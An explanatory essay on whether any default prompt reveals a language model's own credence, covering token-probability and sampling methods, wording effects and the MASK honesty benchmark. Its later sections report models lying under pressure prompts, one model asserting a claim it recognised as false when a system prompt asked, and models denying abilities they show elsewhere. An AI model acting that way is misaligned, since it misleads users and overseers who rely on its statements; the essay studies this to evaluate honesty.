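# Whether a default prompt reveals a language model's own credence

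## What a model's own credence would be and why the prompt matters

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a belief about chances, using the example of someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France. That person believes very strongly that Paris is in France, which is not the same as believing that there is a 99% chance that it is.

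Researchers who evaluate large language models routinely attribute credences to them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that these researchers generally mean this literally. Part of their evidence is that many of the researchers take these measurements because they want honest models. These researchers recognise that a model could produce well-calibrated figures (the claims it rates 80% likely are true 80% of the time) merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has its own credence, which the figures might not match.

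It is hard to say what a model's own credence would be because the probability it gives a proposition changes with the surrounding text. Some researchers hold that one kind of prompt, such as a plain question with no further instructions, reveals the model's own confidence. Others hold that every prompt brings out one perspective among many and that none has special standing.

### Why a model gives no answer without a context

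Mathematically, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives, for every token in its vocabulary, an estimated probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. In Keeling and Street's example, the input "Who directed Fight Club?" might yield "David" on the first draw and "Fincher" on the second.

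Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for every possible input. But the weights don't attach a probability to a proposition until the model is given some text. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) states that a credence "cannot be read off the model's weights". So anyone who measures a model's confidence from its answers measures it in some context, meaning all the text the model has when it answers, including text the user does not see.

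In a chat product the question is often a small part of that text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn text predictors into assistants, describes most of the usual ingredients:

- The chat template: fixed markers, and sometimes fixed wording, that software wraps around a conversation to show where each message begins and who wrote it.
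- The system prompt: instructions, usually from a developer, that come before the conversation. Lambert's playful specimen describes a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate. More ordinary ones supply the date or patch some unwanted behaviour.
- Examples: sample questions with answers, which a questioner can include to demonstrate the task.
- Earlier turns of the same conversation.
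- The question.

Users can easily overlook the template because they don't type it, but it affects the model's output. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, warns that models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models short neutral openings such as "Let's think step by step." Without a template, the models continued the text, often at length and on a topic the opening hadn't mentioned. With a standard template, they often briefly asked what the user wanted to think through. Some templates also contain ordinary prose. The default template for Llama, Meta's family of models, adds one line giving the model's knowledge cutoff date and another giving today's date. For the experiments in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large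 Language Models* (2025), researchers deleted those lines to make Llama's system prompt similar to those of the other models.

A default context is one to which the questioner adds only the question, with no system prompt, examples or assigned role. This is the least a questioner can add, but the context is still not empty.

### Base models, assistants and personas

A model's response to a question also depends on how it was trained. Lambert notes that a base model, which is trained only to predict text, might continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. After post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, the same input produces the answer "Paris". If someone reads a model's confidence from the probability of "yes" after a question, a base model's figure estimates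 how likely a document containing that question is to continue with "yes", while a post-trained model's figure is closer to how likely an assistant is to reply "yes".

Hofweber and colleagues think this difference bears on whether there is any belief to measure. A belief is defective if it is false. They argue that a base model's internal states are not defective as long as they help predict text, even if they are false, so even states that represent the world are not beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states, which may then count as beliefs. But Hofweber and colleagues also raise a doubt about this, because human raters reward what they believe to be true, which makes the link to truth indirect.

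Post-trained models can still produce text in many voices, and role-play accounts of language models start from this fact. A persona is a recognisable bundle of traits, style and expressed beliefs in a model's text. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests an empty string, "You are a helpful assistant.", and prompts for a kindergarten teacher, a Shakespearean actor and a grumpy old man who hates technology. Post-training shapes the assistant persona, which normally answers in a chat, but a one-line system prompt can replace it with another. Asked how likely it is that smartphones have done more harm than good, the grumpy old man and the helpful assistant would probably give different figures.

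### Three ways to measure confidence

Keeling and Street sort the usual techniques into three groups, and use the director of the film *Fight Club* to illustrate each.

A questioner can ask a model "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and take the reply, say 75%, as a credence of 0.75. But the reply is sampled at random, and the same prompt could have produced 70% or 90%. Keeling and Street therefore conclude that a single report cannot directly indicate a credence.

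One way to measure a model's credence in an answer is to ask the same question many times and take the share of replies that give that answer. If a questioner asks "Who directed Fight Club?" 100 times and 95 replies name David Fincher, the model's credence in Fincher is about 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, its credence in Fincher is about 0.40.

**The probability of an answer token.** The questioner gives the model the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability it assigns to "True" as the next token, without sampling any answers. This probability is an estimate of what text comes next, while a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, so treating one as the other needs justification.

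The share of repeated answers has a further weakness, which is that it depends on settings outside the model. The main one is temperature, written T. The model first computes a raw score x for each token, and software converts the scores into probabilities by the rule

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and "yes" has a probability of 0.75 at temperature T = 1. The same scores give "yes" a probability of 0.90 at T = 0.5 and 0.63 at T = 2. The weights have not changed, so at most one of these figures can be the credence. Keeling and Street suggest using T = 1, because training typically uses that value, and sampling from all tokens rather than only the most probable ones. Even with those settings, they find no positive account of why the share of answers should equal a credence. Matta and colleagues state this equality as an explicit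 assumption and note that research using this technique usually leaves it unstated.

The techniques can also give very different results. Matta and colleagues applied all three to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1,500 short factual questions with 16 sampled answers each. Reported numbers and token probabilities clustered at the extremes, and near-certainty was common whether or not the answer was right. The shares of repeated answers covered the whole range. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.25 for the shares, against 0.70 or more for the other two techniques. But Matta and colleagues sampled at T = 0.5, a setting that Keeling and Street would count as distorting, so the shares are not an undistorted measure either. Comparisons between contexts therefore have to use the same technique throughout, or a difference between techniques will look like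 a change in the model's credence.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted theory of belief, since some theories define it by internal representations and others by patterns of behaviour. Keeling and Street judged in 2024 that the existence of model credences was plausible but the evidence inconclusive. Their best evidence came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. Probes do better than chance, but a probe could also do so by detecting some other attitude that happened to correlate with truth, and even a belief-like state need not come in degrees, as credences do. Keeling and Street have since co-written a more permissive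 paper with Grzankowski and colleagues, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which holds that everyday practice gives a defeasible reason to ascribe beliefs to models, in an undemanding sense of "belief". It adds that erratic answers alone do not refute the ascription, because a real capacity can fail to show itself for unrelated reasons.

Newer experiments favour the permissive side. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took the average difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and added or subtracted it while the model answered new multiple-choice questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Probes show only a correlation, but this experiment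 showed that changing the signal changed the model's behaviour. The signal came from a single prompt format, though, so it is unclear whether it would be at the same level in another context. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) also concludes that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. The debate about prompts is over which measurements, if any, capture a model's credences, assuming for the sake of argument that it has them.

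### One proposition, three numbers

An invented example will serve throughout. Take a post-trained model and a proposition p on which the evidence is mixed. A questioner measures confidence each time by the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and gets these results:

| Context | Confidence in p |
| --- | --- |
| "Is it the case that p?", nothing else added | 0.75 |
| "Is it true that p?", nothing else added | 0.60 |
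| A system prompt assigns the role of a sceptical fact-checker, then "Is it the case that p?" | 0.40 |

Setting aside the 0.40 as the fact-checker's credence doesn't settle which number, if any, is the model's own, because two numbers remain, both from default contexts and from questions that mean the same thing. This effect of wording is real, and Keeling and Street use it as an objection to reading credences from token probabilities. Accuracy doesn't settle the question either. If p turns out to be false, the fact-checker prompt gave the most accurate number, which would be a good reason to use that prompt but not a reason to call 0.40 the model's own credence.

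Experiments can test whether a model's answers stay stable when a question is reworded. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 facts to their model in two wordings each, and the share of repeated answers shifted by 0.163 on average. With only 16 samples per wording, some of that shift must be due to chance. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because in a further test on six models the shifts grew as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, when noise alone should have made them shrink. Reported confidence numbers hardly shifted between wordings, but only because they were near certainty almost everywhere, so their stability doesn't show that they track the model's credence.

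A model can have a stable internal state even if its answers are unstable, but that state may be hard to read. Kumaran and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. A wording that worked for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Gemma 3 27B. Yet 13 of 20 paraphrases of the same instruction made Gemma decline more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. If they had tested only the original wording, Gemma would have seemed unable to act on its confidence. In the running example, a probe might read 0.7 from the model's internal activity in all three contexts. The three answers would then be distorted reports of one state, which could be found without a special prompt.

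If the internal state also changes with the context, we need a reason to treat one context as privileged, meaning that its answers count as the model's own credence and answers from other contexts do not. Stability alone is not enough. Suppose the fact-checker prompt gave 0.40 under every rewording of the question while the default figure varied between 0.60 and 0.75. Few people would conclude that the fact-checker's answer is the model's real opinion. A canonical elicitation, a fixed procedure proposed as the correct way to read off a model's credence, also needs a justification beyond stability. Keeling and Street's case for T = 1 shows how a setting can be justified by its role in making the model. It is harder to find a wording with a comparable role. Post-training does put conversations into a chat template, which is some reason to privilege that template, but all three rows of the table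 use the same one, so it doesn't favor any of their prompts.

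## The view that a standard plain question fixes the credence

Hofweber and colleagues hold the most explicit version of the view that one context is privileged. They define a model's credence in a proposition p by its response to the single question "Is it the case that p?", with nothing added. They call this link between response and credence the Minimal Assent Connection. They intend it to supply the missing justification for reading a credence from the probabilities of answer tokens.

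### From the probability of "yes" to a credence

Suppose that after "Is it the case that p?" a model gives a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other ways of agreeing, 0.20 to all the ways of disagreeing and 0.20 to replies that do neither. The simplest proposal equates the credence with the probability of "yes":

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{Is it the case that } p?)$$

This gives 0.50, which is too low, because the model could also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". A questioner could fix this by telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no", or by discarding every other token and rescaling the rest. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, since either fix changes the text or the model, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it stands. They instead add up the probabilities of all assent sequences (the set AS), including long ones such as "I couldn't agree more". If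 q stands for the question, this gives

$$as(p) = \sum_{s \in AS} P(s \mid q)$$

The sum is 0.60, and this is still too low. The model might avoid the question, for instance by replying that an AI language model can't address such issues, and a reply like that doesn't show whether it believes p. So the final definition leaves these replies out. It adds up the probabilities of dissent sequences, such as "no" and "never", to get ds(p), and takes assent as a share of assent and dissent together:

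$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.20} = 0.75$$

If the questioner instead asks "Is it true that p?" and the model gives 0.54 to assent and 0.36 to dissent, the same formula gives 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. These are the two default-context figures from the running example.

Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" and "no" in practice. How closely this approximates the full formula is an empirical question for each model.

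Some evidence also suggests that raw word probabilities are a poor guide to uncertainty about the world. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) used problems for which the correct level of uncertainty can be computed exactly. The spread of a model's raw probabilities over candidate words was essentially uncorrelated with that level. After the researchers grouped words by meaning and calibrated the result, the correlation was 0.74. The Minimal Assent Connection groups words by meaning but doesn't calibrate, so the formula's figures can't be assumed to track the evidence. This doesn't refute the formula, because a model with badly calibrated credences would produce the same pattern even if the formula measured them perfectly.

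### The limits its proponents accept

Hofweber and colleagues say their definition captures revealed belief, meaning belief as it shows in answers to questions. The definition fails for a model that has learned to lie, because such a model assents to things it doesn't believe. They offer no correction for this because they are unsure whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces.

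The formula also returns a number for base models, though its proponents hold that base models generally lack beliefs. For those models, the number measures something other than a credence. The proponents allow a possible exception for a model whose developers deliberately trained it on true text.

The definition also doesn't require a model's credences to be coherent. A model could have a credence of 0.75 in p and 0.40 in not-p, which sum to more than 1. Hofweber and colleagues would count this against the model's rationality, not against their definition. That seems right, because p and not-p are different propositions and a function can assign them values that don't sum to 1. But the same defence doesn't work if "Is it the case that p?" and "Is it true that p?" get different values, because both questions are about p and a function can give p only one value. The definition yields a single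 credence only because it specifies a single wording.

### The objection from equivalent wordings

Keeling and Street consider the same three formulas, which they call the simple, additive and normalised bridge principles, and reject all three. They reject the simple principle because it ignores other ways to agree. They reject the additive one because some of the probability goes to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle", so the totals for agreement and disagreement don't add up to 1.

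The normalised principle, which matches the final form of the Minimal Assent Connection, is hard to apply to words like "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". The rationale for counting "yes" and "no" but not "triangle" is that only the first two express attitudes to the proposition. By that standard, "probably" should count too. But it's hard to see how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence, which is separate from the probability the model assigns to the word.

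Hofweber and colleagues have a good reason to leave out expressions of certainty and doubt. A model should say "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and nobody could test whether it does so if the phrase itself counted towards the credence. But leaving these expressions out loses information. If a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "probably", 0.05 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no", the formula yields a credence of 0.83 and ignores the answer the model would give 90% of the time.

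Keeling and Street argue that even a principle that handled all these words would face the problem of equivalent prompts. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so any principle that ties the credence to one of these questions chooses that question arbitrarily. Matta and colleagues state the underlying requirement that confidence about the world should depend on a question's meaning, so a measure that changes with the wording alone can't faithfully represent that confidence.

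In a footnote, Keeling and Street suggest that researchers might deal with the problem by looking at how consistent the answers are across wordings, but add that this would need its own theoretical justification. It would also mean averaging over many prompts, which gives up the idea of a single default.

### Whether training singles out a prompt

Keeling and Street's case for using temperature 1 and sampling from all tokens suggests a better way to choose. They reason that if a model has credences, its weights must encode them. They say these settings are not arbitrary because they preserve the probabilities that the weights were trained to produce. Other settings distort those probabilities. For example, sampling only from the few most probable tokens can make a model give almost the same answer every time, however uncertain it is.

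The same argument doesn't pick out a standard question as the prompt, because developers can hold the temperature at one value throughout training but can't do this with the text. A base model learns to continue every part of every document in its training data, so "the prompt used in training" could mean any of an enormous number of texts. Documents that open with "Is it the case that p?" are probably rare.

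With a post-trained model, "the prompt used in training" might mean:

- The chat template, which all the wordings share.
- A system prompt, if developers used one throughout post-training. The argument would then favour the context with that system prompt over the plain question.
- The usual wording of users' questions. This probably favours "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" over the philosophers' "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

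A defender could treat the wording closest to the questions in training as the standard one. This has some merit, since a model's reply to a familiar kind of question is less likely to be an accident of odd phrasing. But several wordings could be about equally close. Closeness to training is also only a reason to distrust strange prompts, and it doesn't justify preferring an answer of 0.75 to one of 0.60 when both questions are in ordinary English.

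Training gives a better reason to treat the settings as non-arbitrary for base models than for assistants. At temperature 1, a base model's probabilities are its estimates of the next token. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which changes the probabilities to earn higher rewards. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) note in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* that this can leave the probabilities miscalibrated. But on Hofweber and colleagues' account, it is post-trained models that may have beliefs, so the argument is strongest for models that, on that account, generally have no credences to measure.

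### Convention and approximation

A defender could instead admit that the choice of wording is arbitrary and treat it as a convention. Chemists quote boiling points at a standard pressure, even though a different pressure would have served as well. A standard question would likewise make it easier to compare models.

But the underlying fact about water is how its boiling point varies with pressure. The value at standard pressure is chosen from that relationship by convention and isn't water's "own" boiling point. If credences work the same way, 0.75 is the model's confidence when someone asks "Is it the case that p?", and it is no more the model's own credence than 0.60 is.

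The choice of standard question might also determine which model looks better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. With the original confidence question, Anthropic's Sonnet scored 0.959 and DeepSeek scored 0.920. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's score to 0.944, while Sonnet's fell to 0.927 or lower, reversing their order. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so the reversal could easily be chance, but a researcher comparing models would have to rule out that their ranking depends on the question's wording.

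Another reply is that each wording gives an approximate reading of one underlying credence. In the same study, equivalent prompts changed confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which suggests errors too small to matter for many purposes. Some changes were large, though. Between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 solely because of the prompt, so a system that acted only above that threshold would have treated them differently.

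*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* reports results more favourable to this reply. Its calibrated measurement stayed largely stable across ordinary paraphrases. A measurement that always gave the same figure would also look stable, so the researchers checked that theirs moved when the evidence changed, and it generally moved in the right direction. However, it also moved when they presented the same evidence in a different order.

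The approximation reply works best when different wordings produce answers that scatter around the true value. If the answers are all too high or all too low, averaging over more wordings won't remove the error.

### How the yes/no form itself shifts answers

People who take surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias with classification tasks on legal texts. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. A yes/no prompt asked "Is this clause valid?", so "yes" meant "Valid". Another asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so "no" meant "Valid".

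A model that answered from a fixed judgment would choose the first option, or its equivalent, about equally often in all three versions. Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions give these shares:

| Model | Neutral: first option | Yes/no: "yes" | Disagree: "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
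| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 43% |

Each model answered each version of each question once, at temperature 1, so the shares roughly estimate its average probability of choosing the first option. On that reading, the yes/no form alone lowered GPT-4o's average by about 0.26, several times the average effect of paraphrasing the confidence question.

Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The last column makes this doubtful. Answering "no" to the disagree question means that the clause is valid, and all five models gave that answer less often than they chose "Valid" or its counterpart in the neutral version. A tendency to reject the claim in the question would explain the counts at least as well. Either way, the wording changed the answers.

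The direction of the effect varied in other languages. In German, the yes/no form more than tripled the number of second-option answers from Mistral's model but cut GPT-4o's by 24%, so a correction worked out in English wouldn't carry over. Braun used only legal texts and tried only one prompt per version. The models are also well behind current ones.

The pattern also appears outside legal texts. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on an experiment in which models leaned towards "no" on moral dilemmas, so rephrasing a question could flip the recommendation. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" is at once a verdict, a word and the last option printed. Huang varied the irrelevant factors in balanced pairs of questions and traced the bias to the order and wording of the answers, not to changes in moral judgment.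 Order alone can't explain Braun's results, because the neutral prompts also printed the second option last.

Huang's result should encourage anyone who thinks models have stable credences, since the format may change a model's answer without changing its judgment. But the result is a problem for the Minimal Assent Connection, which would count the format's effect as part of the credence.

A questioner can check for a lean towards "yes" or "no" by asking about both p and not-p. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) says the two answers must agree if a model's reports are to be read as states that don't depend on wording. Suppose the formula gives 0.60 for p and 0.25 for not-p. These add up to 0.85, and an equal lean towards "no" in both answers would explain the missing 0.15. To cancel that lean, the questioner can average 0.60 with 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which gives 0.675 for p and 0.325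 for not-p.

The corrected figures are arguably better credences. Hofweber and colleagues score credences by their squared distance from the truth, where a lower score is better. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's proof that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are. The original pair scores 0.223 if p is true and 0.923 if it is false, while the corrected pair scores 0.211 and 0.911. A model that aims at the truth should therefore prefer the corrected pair. But this doesn't show that the model already has a credence of 0.675, and the questioner needed two questions to get that figure.

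### Asking repeatedly until the starting point stops mattering

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to find a model's background beliefs without relying on any single answer, by adapting a method that psychologists use on people. To find GPT-4's beliefs about how long men live, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again with the new age, and repeated this for 12 rounds without changing the model's weights.

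The method rests on a result about Bayesian reasoners, who combine a prior (their beliefs before seeing the data) with the data. Suppose a reasoner's guess is a random draw from its prior. If the questioner generates data from that guess, and the reasoner draws a new guess from its updated beliefs, the new guess also follows the prior. If these steps are repeated, then under mild conditions the distribution of guesses approaches the prior, whatever the first guess was.

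Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains per task at temperature 1. The resulting distributions looked much like those from experiments on people, although the comparison was mostly by eye. They applied the method to speculative questions too, and got a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI. As a further check, they used the priors to predict GPT-4's separate judgments about cause and effect. These predictions were slightly better than those from a prior that treats all values as equally likely, with correlations of 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

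A chain with two states shows what the method can and can't remove. Imagine that a questioner shows a model its previous verdict on p and asks it to judge again. The model answers "true" with probability 0.8 if its last verdict was "true", and with probability 0.3 if it was "false". Let s be the long-run share of "true" verdicts. It has to satisfy

$$s = 0.8s + 0.3(1 - s)$$

so s = 0.6. If the first verdict is "true", the probability of "true" in later rounds goes 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and so on down towards 0.6. If the first verdict is "false", it goes 0.30, 0.45, 0.525 and so on up towards 0.6. The starting point stops mattering after a few rounds.

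Suppose a different template for the question changes the 0.8 to 0.7 and leaves the 0.3 unchanged. The equation becomes s = 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s), and the chain settles at 0.5 wherever it starts. Repetition removes the influence of the first verdict but not the influence of the wording, because the wording affects every round.

Zhu and Griffiths' prompts were not default contexts either. In the experiments on cause and effect, for instance, a system prompt asked GPT-4 to imagine being a researcher at a biotechnology company. They also tried four other cover stories, and each time GPT-4's result resembled that of people who had read the same story. This is evidence that the method works with more than one prompt, but it doesn't identify a prompt that reveals GPT-4's own prior.

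The method also assumes that the model reasons like a Bayesian and samples its guesses. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that the method can mislead when the model doesn't. In the coin task, a model sees the results of 10 tosses and predicts the number of heads in 100 more, and the questioner uses the prediction to generate the next 10 tosses. If the model just repeats the proportion it has seen, the proportion drifts at random until it reaches no heads or all heads, and then stays there. Many such chains make it look as if the model believes that a coin always lands on the same side. Zhu and Griffiths had found a similar pattern in GPT-4 and interpreted it as a prior.

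Cui and Yu therefore propose varying the chain's starting point. If the model only copies proportions, a chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30% of the time, and one that starts with 7 ends there 70% of the time. GPT-4o mini behaved this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same distribution from every start, centred on a fair coin. On the lifespan task, all the models they tested passed this test.

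GPT-4o also passed the test on coins, because its chains ended at all heads from every starting point. It avoided predicting zero heads, so the chains could only get stuck at all heads. Cui and Yu attribute this to the repeated prompting rather than to a belief about coins. So a result that doesn't depend on the starting point can still be an artefact of the procedure.

Choi and colleagues extend the approach to groups of related questions. Their method starts with a set of true/false answers, then repeatedly picks one question and has the model answer it again with all the other answers in view, in a random order. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 74% with 64 claims at a time. Having the model answer each claim once, in random order and with earlier answers in view, gave 72%.

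The improvement suggests that a single plain answer leaves out some of the information in a model. But the method doesn't uncover one set of credences that the model already had. A model's answers to each question given the others may not fit any single joint probability distribution. When they don't, the chain still settles, and Choi and colleagues describe the result as a compromise. They note that other compromises are possible, and that revisiting the questions in a fixed order can give a different result from picking them at random. Shuffling the answers removes the effect of their order, but the wording of the questions stays fixed, so different wording could still change where the chain settles.

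## The view that belief is what a model says when nothing pressures it

The Minimal Assent Connection depends on one exact wording. Another way to privilege a context is to allow several wordings but exclude anything that gives the model a reason to say what it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of honesty on this idea. It defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

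They needed a definition of belief to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that says something false may be mistaken. On their account, it lies only if it contradicts its belief and intends someone to accept the statement as true.

### How MASK finds a belief

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test then runs as follows:

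1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt, in which honesty conflicts with some other goal. The model might be writing a press statement or a grant proposal that would benefit from a falsehood.
2. Separately, the tester asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms.
3. If the proposition is binary, the tester asks two further questions about related details.
4. Another language model reads each reply and records the answer it commits to, if any. "Some people say" doesn't count as an answer.
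5. If the neutral answers conflict or show no knowledge, the verdict is "no belief", and the model can't have lied. If they agree and the pressured statement contradicts them, the example counts as a lie.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasions and "no belief" verdicts raise it. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

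Some examples in the MASK benchmark have no neutral questions. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post by a researcher who reran the test, counts 274 public examples in which the prompt states the relevant facts. In these examples, the test assumes that the model believes those facts.

The neutral questions don't come in a default context either, because a system prompt precedes them: "You are a helpful assistant."

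Ren and colleagues' comparison depends on the pressure prompt changing what the model says without changing what it believes. They therefore exclude prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something or present a well-researched thesis, because such a prompt might change the model's belief, and the new answer would then be honest. For the same reason, they try to set the scenarios in years that the training data covers, since a model asked about a later year could reasonably infer that things have changed.

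### Evidence that the neutral answers are beliefs

Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency check more often. They take this as support for treating language models as having beliefs that researchers can study.

They also checked whether GPT-4o would admit to its lies. After each pressured answer, they sent a query meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its assigned persona, and counted a "No" as an admission. These self-reports matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled clearly honest or clearly dishonest.

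That figure is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all examples and was explicitly honest in 21.8%, so a model that confessed every time would have agreed with the labels in about 67% of the clear cases. The query is also close to another neutral question about the same fact. The agreement therefore shows that two unpressured measurements tend to match, but it doesn't show what GPT-4o believed under pressure.

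In 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still use the method. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of about 45% for the model it covers and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic report, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

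Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains better evidence for the view than GPT-4o's confessions. This model scored lower than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview because it was more willing to follow system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning before such answers, it recognised that the claim was false but went along with the request, partly because it judged it "low-harm". The belief therefore appears even under pressure, and it matches the answer the model gives without pressure. But the moon landing is a settled question, so the result may not carry over to propositions on which the evidence is mixed.

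### Whether anyone can identify pressure without knowing the belief

If "pressure" means whatever pushes an answer away from the model's belief, the definition is circular, because a tester has to know the belief before deciding which answers count. MASK avoids this by relying on the correct answer, which the writer of a pressure prompt knows, and creating an incentive to assert an incorrect one. Anyone can recognise that incentive by reading the prompt, without knowing what the model believes.

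Asking neutral questions removes pressure that appears in the text, but pressure can also come from training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that models sometimes deny abilities they clearly show in other contexts, possibly because developers trained them to refuse certain requests. It is unclear whether the models know they have these abilities. A plain question about such an ability contains no visible incentive to lie, and a model might give the same denial to all five neutral questions. MASK's definition would then count the denial as the model's belief, although the word "direct" in the definition arguably leaves room for indirect pressure like this. Neutral wording may also hint at which answer the questioner expects.

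Some contexts are hard to classify as pressure or not. In the running example, the sceptical fact-checker prompt lowers the model's confidence in p from 0.75 to 0.40, but it gives no reason to say anything false. If it isn't pressure, the definition gives no reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.40. A defender who counts every assigned role as pressure would need a separate argument that the assistant role is neutral, because "You are a helpful assistant" assigns a role too.

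### What the consistency check can show

The check keeps only beliefs that are stable over at least a handful of questions, so those beliefs aren't evidence that models' beliefs are stable. The share of propositions that pass is still a finding, because it could have been tiny. That share depends partly on how strict the check is, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* mentions that one public implementation used a stricter check than the original.

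Larger models do contradict themselves less often, but they also know more facts, and a model that knows a fact tends to repeat it. This is enough to explain their greater consistency, so the finding doesn't show that their answers depend less on context.

The check couldn't detect such a dependence on the system prompt anyway, because all the neutral questions use the same one. A model could pass when prompted as a helpful assistant and again when prompted as a fact-checker, while stating opposite beliefs. The only reason to favour the assistant's answers would then be that the model gave them without pressure, but it isn't clear that the fact-checker prompt puts the model under pressure.

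### From yes-or-no beliefs to credences

MASK sorts propositions into those the model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it has no belief. A credence of 0.5 doesn't fit any of these, not even the third, because a model that is exactly undecided still has a definite attitude.

Suppose that a model answers each of the five questions independently and says "yes" with probability q. The probability that all five answers agree is

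$$q^5 + (1-q)^5$$

| Probability of "yes" | Chance that all five answers agree |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.60 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 24% |
| 0.90 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

If q is the model's credence, the check would usually return "no belief" for a steady credence of 0.75. Real answers may be less random. A model might say "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.5, and it would then pass the check every time, whether its credence was 0.51 or 0.99. The verdict does not reveal the credence in either case.

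The obvious way to extend this view is to measure the model's confidence under several neutral wordings and treat the range of results as its credence. In the running example, that range is 0.60 to 0.75. An answer given under pressure that fell well outside the range would then suggest that the model was misreporting.

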